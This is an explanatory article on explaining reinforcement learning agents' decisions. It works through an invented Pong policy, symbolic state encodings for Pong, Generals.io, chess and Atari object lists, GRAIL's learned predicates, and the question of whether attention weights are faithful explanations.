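# Explaining reinforcement learning agents' decisions through symbolic features and attention

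## What is there to explain in an agent's decision?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that earn more, without being shown the correct move for each situation. Researchers have built such agents to play video games, steer robots and time traffic lights. What an agent has learned is usually stored in a neural network as thousands or millions of numerical weights, which a person can't interpret by reading them. The field of explainable reinforcement learning aims to explain, in terms people can follow, why an agent acts as it does.

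How useful an explanation can be depends largely on what the agent receives as input. Knowing that a particular pixel was white doesn't help anyone understand a decision. If the agent instead receives symbolic features, which are named quantities such as the height of a ball or the distance to a wall, an explanation can point to the quantities that mattered. Many networks also compute attention weights, which are shares between 0 and 1 that determine how much each input element contributes when the network combines several of them. Whether the element with the largest weight is the agent's reason depends on what one wants explained and on what would make an explanation true.

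### One game of Pong

In Pong, two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle. In the standard research version, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the agent controls the right paddle and a built-in program controls the enemy paddle on the left.

At every time step the agent observes the state, a description of the current situation. Here the description is an image of 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers. Each value is a state feature. One image does not show which way the ball is travelling, so designers commonly supply several frames at once or give the network a memory. The agent then picks one of the six actions the software offers, but Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that only up and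 down matter for play.

The game moves on to a new state and the agent receives a reward: 1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one, 0 the rest of the time. A full game, one episode, ends when a side reaches 21 points, and *Learning to Play Pong using Policy Gradient Learning* (2018) describes the consequence for training: thousands of frames carry a reward of 0, and only now and then does a 1 or a −1 turn up. The move that won the point may lie dozens of frames before the reward. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

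G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point the agent wins 60 steps from now adds 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, to the present return.

Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Often it also produces an estimate of the value function V(s), the average return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. A related function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards.

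An agent's policy, which chooses its actions, and its value estimate, which predicts how well it will do, can need different explanations even when one network computes both. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, drew separate saliency maps for the two, which score how strongly each output depends on each part of the image. The regions that mattered most for the choice of action were generally very different from those that mattered for the value estimate.

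### A Pong policy small enough to check

A trained network is too large to check an explanation against by hand. An invented policy is not, and the one below will serve for the worked examples. Nobody trained it; its coefficients are there to make the arithmetic easy and the problem visible. It observes three symbolic features, the heights of the ball, of its own paddle and of the enemy paddle, and it has two actions, up and down. Heights grow downwards, as rows of pixels on a screen do, so a ball at 60 is lower than a paddle at 40. The policy is:

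P(down) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

z = 0.02 × (ball − own paddle) + 0.18 × (enemy paddle − own paddle)

The first line turns any number z into a probability. At z = 0 the agent is equally likely to go up or down, and it becomes more likely to go down as z increases. If the agent's own paddle is at 40, the ball at 60 and the enemy paddle at 58, then z = 0.02 × 20 + 0.18 × 18 = 0.40 + 3.24 = 3.64, and P(down) is 0.974.

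Rearranging the second line shows what the policy is up to:

z = 0.2 × (0.1 × ball + 0.9 × enemy paddle − own paddle)

The agent steers towards a weighted average of two heights, with 10% of the weight on the ball and 90% on the enemy paddle. In the state above, this average is 58.2, less than two units from the ball. The enemy program follows the ball, so the two heights stay close together for most of a game and the agent's paddle ends up near the ball. A spectator would say that the agent is watching the ball, but it is mostly copying the enemy. The enemy's height is a shortcut, a cue that works in training only because it correlates with the cue that matters. The defect is realistic, since Delfosse and colleagues found trained Pong agents relying on the same cue.

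### Why this action, when in general, and which moments counted

Someone may ask why this agent moved down in one particular state. The answer has to mention features of that state and address an alternative that the question usually leaves unstated. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai et al., 2026) draws on philosophy and psychology for the point that people who ask "why P?" mean "why P rather than Q?", and that a different Q calls for a different answer. With only two actions, the alternative to down is always up. In the full game it could also be standing still, and a good reason for moving down rather than up may not explain why the agent moved rather than stood still.

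*STACHE* (2025) explains a single decision by determining how stable it is and what would change it. Both questions have exact answers for the invented policy. If the ball and the agent's own paddle stay where they are, down remains the more likely action until the enemy paddle rises from 58 to about 37.8. Above that height, up is more likely.

One can also ask when the agent moves down in general, and the answer is a rule that covers all states. For the invented policy, the rule is short. The agent probably moves down whenever its paddle is above the mixed height of ball and enemy. For a network with a million weights, any short rule will be an approximation.

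Explaining single actions, however many, may not explain an agent's general behaviour. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a music service that picks songs from a catalogue of millions and works well, except that it plays one particular song for 10% of all requests. Each choice is unobjectionable and leaves nothing to explain, so the fault exists only in the total. An account of the entire policy would bury the fault among everything the service does properly. They propose defining a recurring behaviour as a number computed from the policy, which one can then try to explain. For Pong, this number could be the probability of moving away from the ball, averaged over a fixed set of states.

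The remaining request is to explain a result. If the agent loses, for example, its developer may want to know where the game went wrong. Reasons for single actions don't answer that question. While the ball is flying towards the enemy, the agent may move down with probability 0.974 for a clear reason, but the move may make no difference because there is plenty of time to come back. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, therefore look for the time steps that contributed most to the final reward. They record the agent's games, fit a second model that predicts each game's final reward from its states and actions, and use that model to estimate how important each time step was.

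Sometimes only a few of an agent's decisions have much effect on the outcome. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a language-model agent that answers questions by searching the web. For each of 294 states from 70 tasks, they sampled the agent's action several times, let the agent continue after each one, and used the standard deviation of the final reward to measure how critical the state was. The choice of action had almost no effect on the outcome in more than half of the states, while the standard deviation exceeded 0.4 in around 10%. At least for this agent, an explanation that gave every step equal space would be mostly about steps that hardly mattered.

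In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences of moves.

### Where an explanation gets its evidence

One way to explain a decision is to examine the trained network's attention weights or its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input. This requires access to the network's internals, and often a particular network design.

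Another way is to probe the network without looking inside it. The investigator changes something in the input, runs the policy again and records what happens to the action. Probing works on any policy, including one whose weights are secret, but it only reveals the effects of the changes the investigator tries.

One can instead avoid the opaque network and train a policy that people can read, such as a decision tree, a list of rules or a short formula like the one above. Researchers call such policies intrinsically interpretable, and they call explanations that come after training post-hoc (*TREX*, 2026).

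A common compromise is the surrogate policy, a readable policy that learns to imitate an opaque one. Saulières counts 34 works of this type. A surrogate helps a reader understand the original policy only to the extent that the two agree.

Readable policies are often the safe choice, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim somebody has to verify. Their example is attention. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation of how a network works, until a series of experiments on language models cast doubt on what the weights reveal. The claim is easier to verify for the invented Pong policy, because its formula is the whole computation.

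### True explanations and convincing ones

Jacovi and Goldberg focus mainly on two properties that people tend to confuse but that may not coincide. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drives the policy's choice, and plausibility is how convincing a person finds the explanation.

In the earlier state, with the agent's paddle at 40, the ball at 60 and the enemy paddle at 58, the agent almost certainly moves down. Here are two possible explanations.

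- The agent moved down because the ball was below its paddle.
- The agent moved down because the enemy paddle was below its paddle.

The enemy term supplies 3.24 of the 3.64 that make up z, or 89%, so the explanation by the enemy paddle is largely faithful. It is implausible, though, because it sounds like a mistake. The explanation by the ball is largely unfaithful but plausible, and most people would accept it at once because getting to the ball is the point of the game.

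One can find this out without the formula. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) gives a criterion that works on any policy one can run: the claim that an agent would take action a in an edited state is true exactly when the policy outputs a for that state. If the ball is moved to 20, above the agent's paddle, and nothing else changes, anyone who believed the ball explanation would expect the agent to go up. But z is −0.40 + 3.24 = 2.84, and the agent still goes down with probability 0.945. No ball position on the screen would make going up more likely than going down, because the ball's height would have to be less than −122.

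Recorded games would not have exposed the error so easily. In ordinary play the enemy paddle is close to the ball, so both explanations predict the same moves nearly all the time, and a large collection of games would appear to confirm either. Only a state in which the ball and the enemy are far apart can distinguish them. Such states hardly ever occur against this enemy, so the policy's behavior in them arguably matters only if the agent will also face enemies that play differently.

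People watching real agents face the same difficulty. Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they first thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The saliency maps suggested instead that, while the agent lined up the shot, its output depended on little besides the position of its own paddle, and not even on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the opponent and the ball behaved predictably. This explanation may well be closer to the truth, but it is an interpretation of saliency maps and needs to be tested separately.

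Plausibility also depends on the audience. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats it as relative to the user's knowledge and biases, and as something researchers can measure by asking users. A programmer who knew how the Pong enemy works might find the enemy explanation natural. Faithfulness does not depend on the audience, so Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of its evaluation, since people who could already tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

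Jacovi and Goldberg point out that even useful explanations can be unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answers. A convincing but false explanation can also do harm, as in their example of a judge who mistakes one for the real basis of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

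They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the policy leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find a state where it fails. The explanation "because the enemy paddle was below" omits the ball, which has some influence, but it is still far better than the alternative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models that explain their own answers, offers a practical way to grade explanations by how well they help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The enemy explanation scores well by this standard because it predicts the move down when the ball is at 20.

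If a decision comes from three features and a known formula, anyone with a calculator can check whether an explanation gives the true reasons for it. Nobody can inspect a large network's true reasons to make that comparison, so researchers rely on indirect tests. These tests make different assumptions, and their results can vary from one task or model to the next. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

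## How is a game state turned into symbolic features?

The invented Pong policy takes three heights as input, but the game only produces an image. Somebody has to choose the ball's height as a feature and write a program that measures it. The result is a symbolic encoding, a description of the game state as named objects, properties, relations or facts instead of pixels. Any later explanation based on input features can only use the features in this encoding.

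### Stacks of maps

Designers often encode the state of a game played on a board as a stack of maps, called channels, each of which records one property of every cell. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) uses 38 channels for an agent that plays Generals.io, an online strategy game. In the two-player version, both sides move armies across a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells and try to capture the other's base, the general. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, and fog hides the rest. A public scoreboard shows each side's total land and army.

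| Channels | What the map holds for each cell | How long a value lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Army units on visible cells: all units, the agent's, the enemy's, neutral ones | Current step |
| 4–5 | Whether the agent has ever seen the cell, and whether it has seen an enemy there | Whole game |
| 6–8 | Generals, castles (which produce units) and mountains found so far | Whole game |
| 9–13 | Neutral, own and enemy cells, fog, and structures hidden in the fog | Current step |
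| 14–15 | Turn number, and position in a 50-turn production cycle (same value in every cell) | Current step |
| 16–19 | Land and army totals of both sides (same value in every cell) | Current step |
| 20–21 | Size of the enemy army last seen on the cell, and how long ago that was | Until the next sighting |
| 22–23 | Column and row | Fixed |
| 24–37 | Changes in own and enemy army over the last seven steps | Seven steps |

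Channels 20 and 21 record how many enemy units the agent last saw on a cell and how long ago it saw them. If the agent sees twelve enemy units on a cell and fog then covers it, twenty steps later channel 20 still holds 12, and channel 21 holds log(1 + 20)/5, which is about 0.61 with the natural logarithm. The units may have left long ago, so an explanation that cites twelve enemy units on that cell would match the agent's input but could be wrong about the game.

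The researchers trained the agent without any records of human play and rewarded it only for winning or losing. It then ranked first in ten weekly standings in a row against human players and other bots. But its input still contains a good deal of human knowledge, because the researchers chose this vocabulary. For example, every plain cell a player owns gains one unit every 50 turns, so the moment just before that is a good time to grab land. Channel 15 encodes the phase of this cycle, so the network didn't have to learn it.

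Some of the channel names are imprecise. The encoding pads every board to 24 by 24 cells and marks the padding as mountains once it comes within sight, so "mountain" can mean the edge of the board. Straka and colleagues describe channel 5 as marking cells where the agent has observed an enemy unit, but their update rule also marks the eight cells around each visible enemy cell. The channels also overlap. On visible cells, channel 0 is the sum of channels 1 to 3. Blanking out the channel for the agent's own army might therefore change its moves very little, even if the policy depends heavily on that army, because the same numbers are still available elsewhere in the input.

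The network is a transformer, which takes its input as a set of tokens (lists of numbers) and combines them using attention weights. Straka and colleagues divide the grid into 64 patches of 3 by 3 cells and turn each patch into one token. Each patch holds 342 numbers, 38 properties for each of its 9 cells, and the network mixes them before applying attention. An attention weight can therefore identify a patch, but not a single cell or property within it. Two more tokens contain the enemy's army and land totals over the last 512 steps. Training games lasted about 730 turns on average, so by the end of a typical game these tokens no longer include the earliest totals.

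No channel represents an attack or a feint, although feints are part of the game. The agent may well respond to a feint, but an explanation built from these channels could only list the army counts, and readers would have to recognise the feint themselves.

### One token per chess square

In chess, the same kind of stack can be divided into individual squares. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes how Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns by playing itself, starts from twelve maps, one for each type of piece in each colour. The network then receives one token per square, made up of that square's numbers from all the maps.

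*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes each square in a position with twelve numbers, one for each type of own and enemy piece. The number for the piece on the square is 1 and the others are 0. If the square is empty, all twelve are 0. The encoding includes the current position and the seven before it, so each square has 96 numbers. The board is always turned to face the side to move, so pieces are labelled as own or enemy rather than White or Black. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) uses a closely related encoding with 112 numbers per square. The extra 16 cover castling, en passant captures, the time since the last capture or pawn move, and whether any of the eight positions is a repetition.

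Leaving out the extra numbers limits what an explanation can mention. One of Monroe and colleagues' networks predicts human players' moves from only the pieces over eight positions and the players' ratings. If a king left its square and came back before those eight positions, the input looks the same as if it had never moved, although the player can no longer castle. No explanation of this network can therefore cite the lost right to castle. The omission probably has little effect on overall performance, since early experiments showed no noticeable effect when Monroe and colleagues added such information to a version for the Leela engine. However, a feature that adds almost nothing on average can still be the whole reason for a move in a rare position.

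*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) turns a position's FEN string, a standard one-line notation, into 77 tokens. These include castling rights but no earlier positions, so the network can't tell when a move would repeat a position for the third time, a repetition that allows a player to claim a draw. Allie, a program that predicts human moves, represents a position by the moves that led to it. Its attention is therefore over earlier moves, whereas Chessformer's is over squares.

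The arrangement of the tokens also matters. Monroe and colleagues criticise an earlier chess transformer that numbered the squares in one long line and weakened attention between tokens far apart in that line. This made the connection between two opposite corners of the board the weakest, although a bishop can travel between them in one move. Low attention between those corners would partly reflect the numbering.

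Each Chessformer token starts out as one square, so an attention weight connects two identifiable squares on the board. Monroe and colleagues also extracted features from the network and found that many of them matched tactics such as forks, with the strongest activity on the squares involved. However, the encoding doesn't label forks. The researchers chose that label after looking at the positions where a feature was most active, so it is an interpretation that could be wrong, unlike "knight on e5", which is part of the encoding.

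### Lists of objects

The Atari console stores the state of a game in 128 bytes of memory, and *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) used each of the 1,024 bits as a feature. To capture relations between bits, it also added the logical AND of every pair, which gives another 523,776 features. The memory is a compact description of the game, but these features aren't symbolic because they have no names.

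*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) labelled the bytes of memory that store particular variables in 22 games, including Pong. These bytes often still need decoding. In Kangaroo, for example, the memory stores the player's height as a category instead of a position on the screen. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, therefore wrote programs that turn the memory into a list of objects, each with a category, position, size and colour. To find out what the bytes meant, they compared them with the objects visible on the screen during play and changed single bytes to see what moved.

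OCAtari can also find objects in the image by their colour, but this takes some knowledge of the game. In Pong, for example, the enemy paddle and the score digits have the same colour, so the program has to use their position on the screen to tell them apart. Reading the memory is about 50 times faster on average, and it was more accurate than the neural object detectors of the time. On Pong, the memory method scored 94.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed and spurious objects, while two neural detectors scored 87.4 and 10.7.

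For Pong, the list contains the ball, the two paddles and the two score displays, which a setting can remove. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents using only the positions of the moving objects in the last two frames. For Pong, this input is 3 objects × 2 coordinates × 2 frames = 12 numbers, compared with 100,800 for a single image. Across eight games, these agents did at least as well as agents that learned from pixels.

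The object list read from memory does not always match the screen. While an agent played Pong at random, the image method confirmed the listed ball only 60% of the time, although the list never missed a visible ball. This is probably because some objects disappear from the screen for a few frames, for example after a lost point, while their positions remain in memory. Delfosse and colleagues keep hidden objects in the list on purpose, because this helps programs that track objects over time. But a viewer told that the agent reacted to the ball might find no ball in the frame.

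OCAtari's definition of an object causes the larger loss of information. It counts small elements that the player can interact with as objects and treats walls and mazes as background. This does little harm in Pong, since an agent can learn where the ball bounces. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, walls are the obvious reason for most turns, and explanations based on the object list cannot include them. Delfosse and colleagues considered adding the mazes by hand but had not found a suitable way to represent them.

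*Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021) reports that Pong is one of six games that use the paddle controller, a dial whose position is part of the game state but is not stored even in the console's full memory. The object list includes the on-screen paddle but not the dial that moves it.

### Relations, and why their choice changes the explanation

An object list gives the heights of the ball and the paddle, but a player cares about the gap between them. A relational feature, such as this gap, is a value computed from two or more objects. The invented policy uses the gap between its own paddle and the ball, and the gap between its own paddle and the enemy paddle. In the state used earlier (own paddle 40, ball 60, enemy paddle 58), these gaps are 20 and 18. If all three objects move down by 30 units, the gaps stay the same and so does the decision.

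This makes learning easier because the agent doesn't need to relearn the same response at every height, but it also discards information. The gaps alone don't show whether the paddle is in the middle of the screen or already at the bottom, where it can't go any lower. If the designer used unsigned distances, a ball 20 units above the paddle would look the same as one 20 units below it, and the policy could not choose a direction.

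The designer also has to choose which relations to compute, and several choices can describe the same policy. Here is the quantity z, which decides the probability of moving down, in three vocabularies:

| Features | Formula for z | Terms in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Three heights | 0.02 × ball + 0.18 × enemy − 0.20 × own | 1.20 + 10.44 − 8.00 |
| Gaps from own paddle to ball and to enemy | 0.02 × (ball − own) + 0.18 × (enemy − own) | 0.40 + 3.24 |
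| Gap from own paddle to ball, gap from ball to enemy | 0.20 × (ball − own) + 0.18 × (enemy − ball) | 4.00 − 0.36 |

All three add up to 3.64, and their totals match in every other state too, because they are the same policy. But their terms suggest different reasons for the agent's decision. When the gaps are measured from the agent's paddle, the enemy term makes up 89% of the total. When the gap from ball to enemy is used instead, the ball-distance term is larger than the total, and the term that includes the enemy is a small correction. Someone who treated the terms as reasons would then conclude that the agent watches the ball.

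If the ball moves to 20, the ball gap in the last vocabulary becomes −20 and contributes −4.00, but the gap from ball to enemy grows from −2 to 38 and contributes 6.84. The sum is 2.84, as before. Moving the ball always changes both features, so we can't infer much about the ball's effect from the size of either term alone. Moving the ball has the same effect in all three vocabularies, even though each feature's share depends on the vocabulary.

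### Predicates and facts

Turning numbers into sentences requires predicates, which are named statements about the state that are true or false, or true to a degree. In the Pong example, "the ball is below the agent's paddle" is true whenever the ball gap is positive. Programs often store such statements as triples of a thing, a relation and another thing, such as (ball, below, own paddle). Text-adventure agents such as HEX-RL collect these triples in a knowledge graph.

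Predicates are the closest of these encodings to ordinary language, but they can discard a lot of information. When the agent's paddle is at 40, the ball is at 60 and the enemy paddle is at 38, z is 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04, and the agent is slightly more likely to go down than up. If the enemy paddle is at 30 instead, z is 0.40 − 1.80 = −1.40, and the probability of going down falls to 0.20. In both states, the ball is below the agent's paddle and the enemy paddle is above it. A rule that uses only these two facts cannot reproduce both decisions, and an explanation built on them cannot include the fact that the enemy paddle was too far above.

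Designers can add a predicate such as "far above", or let a predicate be true to a degree. Either way, someone has to define where "far" begins. In most systems of this kind, an expert writes that definition by hand for each game, and it doesn't always work in another game. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "left of". In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders between platforms, being left of a ladder is useful only on the same platform. In Seaquest, a submarine can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, the player's position matters relative to the midpoint between two flags.

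### Do learned symbols keep their meanings?

The agent can learn the symbols' definitions instead of being given them, but then a symbol's name no longer guarantees its meaning. For example, suppose a program sees pictures of several digits and learns only from their sum. A sum of 5 could be 2 + 3 or 1 + 4, so the program can misread the digits and still get the sum right.

Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*, measured this on images with up to three digits. A standard model that combined a neural network with the rules of addition got 90.7% of the sums right but averaged only 55.4% on the digits themselves, with large variation. On new combinations of digits, its accuracy on the sums fell to 35.8%. Their own model, which also learns which parts of the image are objects, got 90.0% of the new sums right but scored only 65.5%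 on the digits in those images. Solutions that satisfy the rules with the wrong symbols are called reasoning shortcuts. Ordinary success does not reveal them, just as it does not reveal the Pong agent's reliance on the enemy paddle.

GRAIL faces the same problem with rewards in place of sums. Its agent has rules such as this one for Kangaroo, in slightly simplified form:

go right, if the agent is left of a ladder

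The OCAtari program supplies the objects. Each spatial predicate appears in the rules as a plain phrase, such as "left of", but is computed by a small neural network with about 2,300 weights. The network receives the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects, divided by the width and height of the screen, and returns a truth value between 0 and 1. The rules combine these truth values into action probabilities. When an action earns a reward, training adjusts the predicates along with the rest of the policy, so "left of" gradually comes to mean whatever helps the rules earn reward.

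Reward alone doesn't fix the meaning. As Shindo and colleagues point out, nothing in it prevents an agent from swapping "left" and "right". They therefore ask a language model to write a generic definition of each predicate as a short piece of code. During training, the agent pays a penalty when its own predicate departs from that definition:

total loss = playing loss + c × (1 − g × t/T) × disagreement

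Here c sets the strength of the guidance, t/T is the fraction of training completed, and g determines how far the guidance fades by the end. The disagreement is averaged over a 49 by 49 grid of possible offsets. If the generic definition gives a truth value p and the agent's predicate gives v, the penalty at that offset is −[p × log v + (1 − p) × log(1 − v)]. For p = 0.9, the penalty is about 0.33 when v is also 0.9 and about 2.08 when v is 0.1. The agent can still depart from the definition if the reward is large enough.

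The agent first learns its predicates in a simplified game without enemies, where only the rules choose its actions. Shindo and colleagues compared its average returns in this game with those of agents whose predicates came from other sources. The ranges of returns cover two language models.

| Source of the predicates' meaning | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
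| Definitions written by a language model, without learning | 910–1,112 | 559–783 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| Learned from reward with guidance (GRAIL) | 3,540–3,625 | 874–981 |

In Kangaroo, guidance and learning together nearly matched the experts' definitions, but neither was enough alone. In Seaquest, agents earned almost as much with predicates learned from reward alone as with the experts' definitions, even though nothing constrained the learned predicates to match their names. A high return is therefore weak evidence that a predicate named "left of" represents that relation.

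Moving away from a predicate's generic definition isn't necessarily a fault. In Kangaroo, the agents reached more goals as their predicates moved further from it. In Skiing, one agent's "left of flag" sensibly came to mean to the left of a flag and some way above it, because a skier has to steer before reaching the gate. A reader who took the phrase literally would misunderstand the agent slightly, but one sentence of explanation could correct that.

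### The wrong ladder

Other departures were clear errors. Shindo and colleagues show Kangaroo agents whose "left of ladder" and "right of ladder" features were active for ladders on a different platform. In two further examples, "on ladder" was biased towards the top platform even when the relevant ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top earns a large reward. The agents still earned reasonable returns. These errors typically arose when the guidance was too weak. The examples are individual cases, so they don't show how common such errors are.

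The encoding may have made the confusion more likely. The predicate's network receives the offset between the player and a ladder but no information about platforms, so it can only approximate "on the same platform" by a range of vertical offsets. If that range is too wide, it includes ladders on the floor above.

Suppose the agent stands to the right of the only ladder on its platform, and there is another ladder further right on the platform above. The faulty predicate is true for the upper ladder, so the rule fires and the agent goes right. The explanation is "the agent went right because it was left of a ladder". This describes the rule exactly, but a person watching will take "a ladder" to mean one the agent can walk to, and will expect the agent to turn and climb. Checking the rule more carefully would not help, because the error is in the predicate.

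The invented Pong policy gives an extreme example. Its entire formula for P(down), including the part that depends on the enemy paddle, could be defined as a single feature named "ball below". The policy would then have one rule, "go down to the degree that ball below is true", which would match it perfectly in every state. Yet with the ball at 20, well above the agent's paddle, "ball below" would still be true to degree 0.945.

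GRAIL's design rules out that trick, because a predicate about the ball and the agent's paddle would receive only the offset between those two objects and so could not depend on the enemy's position. Restricting a symbol's inputs limits what it can come to mean but does not ensure that the meaning is right, as the ladders show. The restriction also makes the predicates easier to inspect. Because only two numbers go in, a single heat map can show the truth value for every position of the player around a ladder, which is how Shindo and colleagues found the errors.

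In the full game, even correct predicates would explain only part of the behaviour. There GRAIL mixes the rules with a second network that works from pixels:

action probabilities = β × pixel network + (1 − β) × rules

The weight β changes from state to state. If it is 0.8 when the agent jumps, the rules have a weight of only 0.2 in the mixture, and the predicates may have had little influence on the jump.

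## How is attention over symbolic features read as an explanation?

A symbolic encoding names the things an explanation can mention, but it doesn't show which of them mattered for a particular move. In a network that uses attention, the weights seem to show this, because every object or fact has a weight and the weights always add up to 1.

### How a network computes the weights

Suppose a Pong agent receives three objects: the ball, the enemy paddle and the score display. The network computes a query, a list of numbers that depends on the agent's current internal state. For each object, it also computes a key, a list of the same length that depends on the object. An object's score is the dot product of the query and the object's key, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the query is (2, 1) and the ball's key is (1, 0), the ball's score is 2 × 1 + 1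 × 0 = 2. With keys of (0, 1) and (0, 0), the enemy paddle scores 1 and the score display scores 0.

A function called softmax then turns each score s into a weight w:

w_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + exp(s_3))

Every object also has a value, which is the information the network passes on about it. Values are usually long lists of numbers, but this example uses a single number, the object's distance below the agent's own paddle. In the earlier state, this is 20 for the ball and 18 for the enemy paddle, and we set the score display's value to 0. The attention step multiplies each object's value by its weight and adds the products.

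| Object | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Enemy paddle | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 18 | 4.4 |
| Score display | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Sum | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | 17.7 |

The later layers compute the action from the value 17.7. Because the weights are shares of a total, each one depends on all the attention scores. If the designer removes the score display, the ball's weight rises from 0.67 to 0.73 even though nothing about the ball has changed.

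Most networks run several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Many also use self-attention, in which every object has a query as well as a key, so the result is a table of weights between pairs of objects.

### From a weight to a sentence

To turn the weights into an explanation, a program can insert the name of the object with the largest weight into a template. The weights above give "the agent moved down because of the ball". This explanation is reliable only if an object's weight measures its influence on the action, which nothing in the calculation guarantees. If the ball had been only 1 unit below the paddle and the weights had stayed the same, the explanation would still have named the ball, even though the ball would have contributed 0.67 to the sum and the enemy paddle 4.4.

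The assumption works fairly well for the invented Pong policy. That policy steers towards 0.1 × ball + 0.9 × enemy paddle, which is what an attention step computes from scores of 0 and 2.2. The enemy paddle has the larger weight and is also the main cause. This works because both values are heights on the same scale and the rest of the policy uses their weighted sum directly. However, the policy subtracts the height of its own paddle after the attention step, so that paddle has no weight, even though moving it from 40 to 60 changes z from 3.64 to −0.36 and makes "up" the more likely action.

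For large networks, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention weights as a source of hypotheses that researchers still have to test, for example by ablation (switching off parts of the network).

Reading attention as an explanation requires choosing which weights to read and how to combine them. In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) studied driving agents that receive 280 named tokens: 200 for points on the road, 40 for other vehicles and road users, 25 for traffic lights, 10 for the planned route and 5 for the agent's own car. They averaged the weights over all heads and queries in one layer, then summed them by category. In one agent, the road received 52.1% of the attention and the route 16.4%. But the road has 71% of the tokens, so an average road token received only 0.73 times an equal share, while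 an average route token received about 4.6 times. The same weights could therefore defensibly be read as pointing to the road, which received more attention in total, or to the route, which received more per token.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues were interested in how the reward affects attention. They compared three agents with the same architecture and training data:

- An agent that only received penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights gave the route 7.1% of its attention, measured in just three traffic scenarios.
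- An agent that also received rewards for following the route gave it 33.5%.
- An agent with further terms for comfort, speed and distance from other vehicles gave it 16.4%.

The last two agents had identical route rewards, so the weight on the route doesn't simply measure how much the reward depends on the route. Each reward was used to train one network, so some of the difference could also be chance variation between training runs. All three rewards produced similarly accurate driving. The researchers explicitly do not claim that attention explains the agents' decisions.

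Choosing a head can be just as difficult. Straka and colleagues examined the 56 heads of their Generals.io agent and found most of them hard to interpret. Many heads also seemed to change function as the game changed, for example on first contact with the enemy. One head focused on likely locations of the enemy's general. They could reasonably say that this head represents possible locations, but they note that they haven't established what it does for the policy.

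### Regions, objects and predicates

Early work interpreted attention over parts of an image. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) trained agents on 57 Atari games. A vision network turned the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 cells, each with a key and a value. The agent used its memory of the previous time step to produce four queries. Each query gave a weighted sum of the values, and the agent saw the current screen only through these four sums. This bottleneck didn't hurt performance overall. The median score was 407% of the human level, compared with 285% for a strong network without attention.

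The attention weights formed bright patches on the screen, usually on the player, enemies and the score. In Breakout, a bright spot appeared on the ball's path, and the agent moved once the ball reached it. Mott and colleagues pasted an extra fish into the image of Seaquest at a time and place where none ever appeared in training, and the agent attended to it, approached and fired. In four games, they set every weight less than a tenth of the largest to zero, and the scores did not fall. This suggests that the dark regions could safely be ignored, but it doesn't show that every bright region mattered. They caution that the maps may not be a complete explanation.

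An agent's value estimate and its choice of action can also depend on different attention heads. In Ms. Pac-Man, one head mainly affected the action and another the value estimate. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar split in an agent that attends to separate objects. The agent's value network attended only to the object that yields the reward, while its policy network also gave some weight to other objects.

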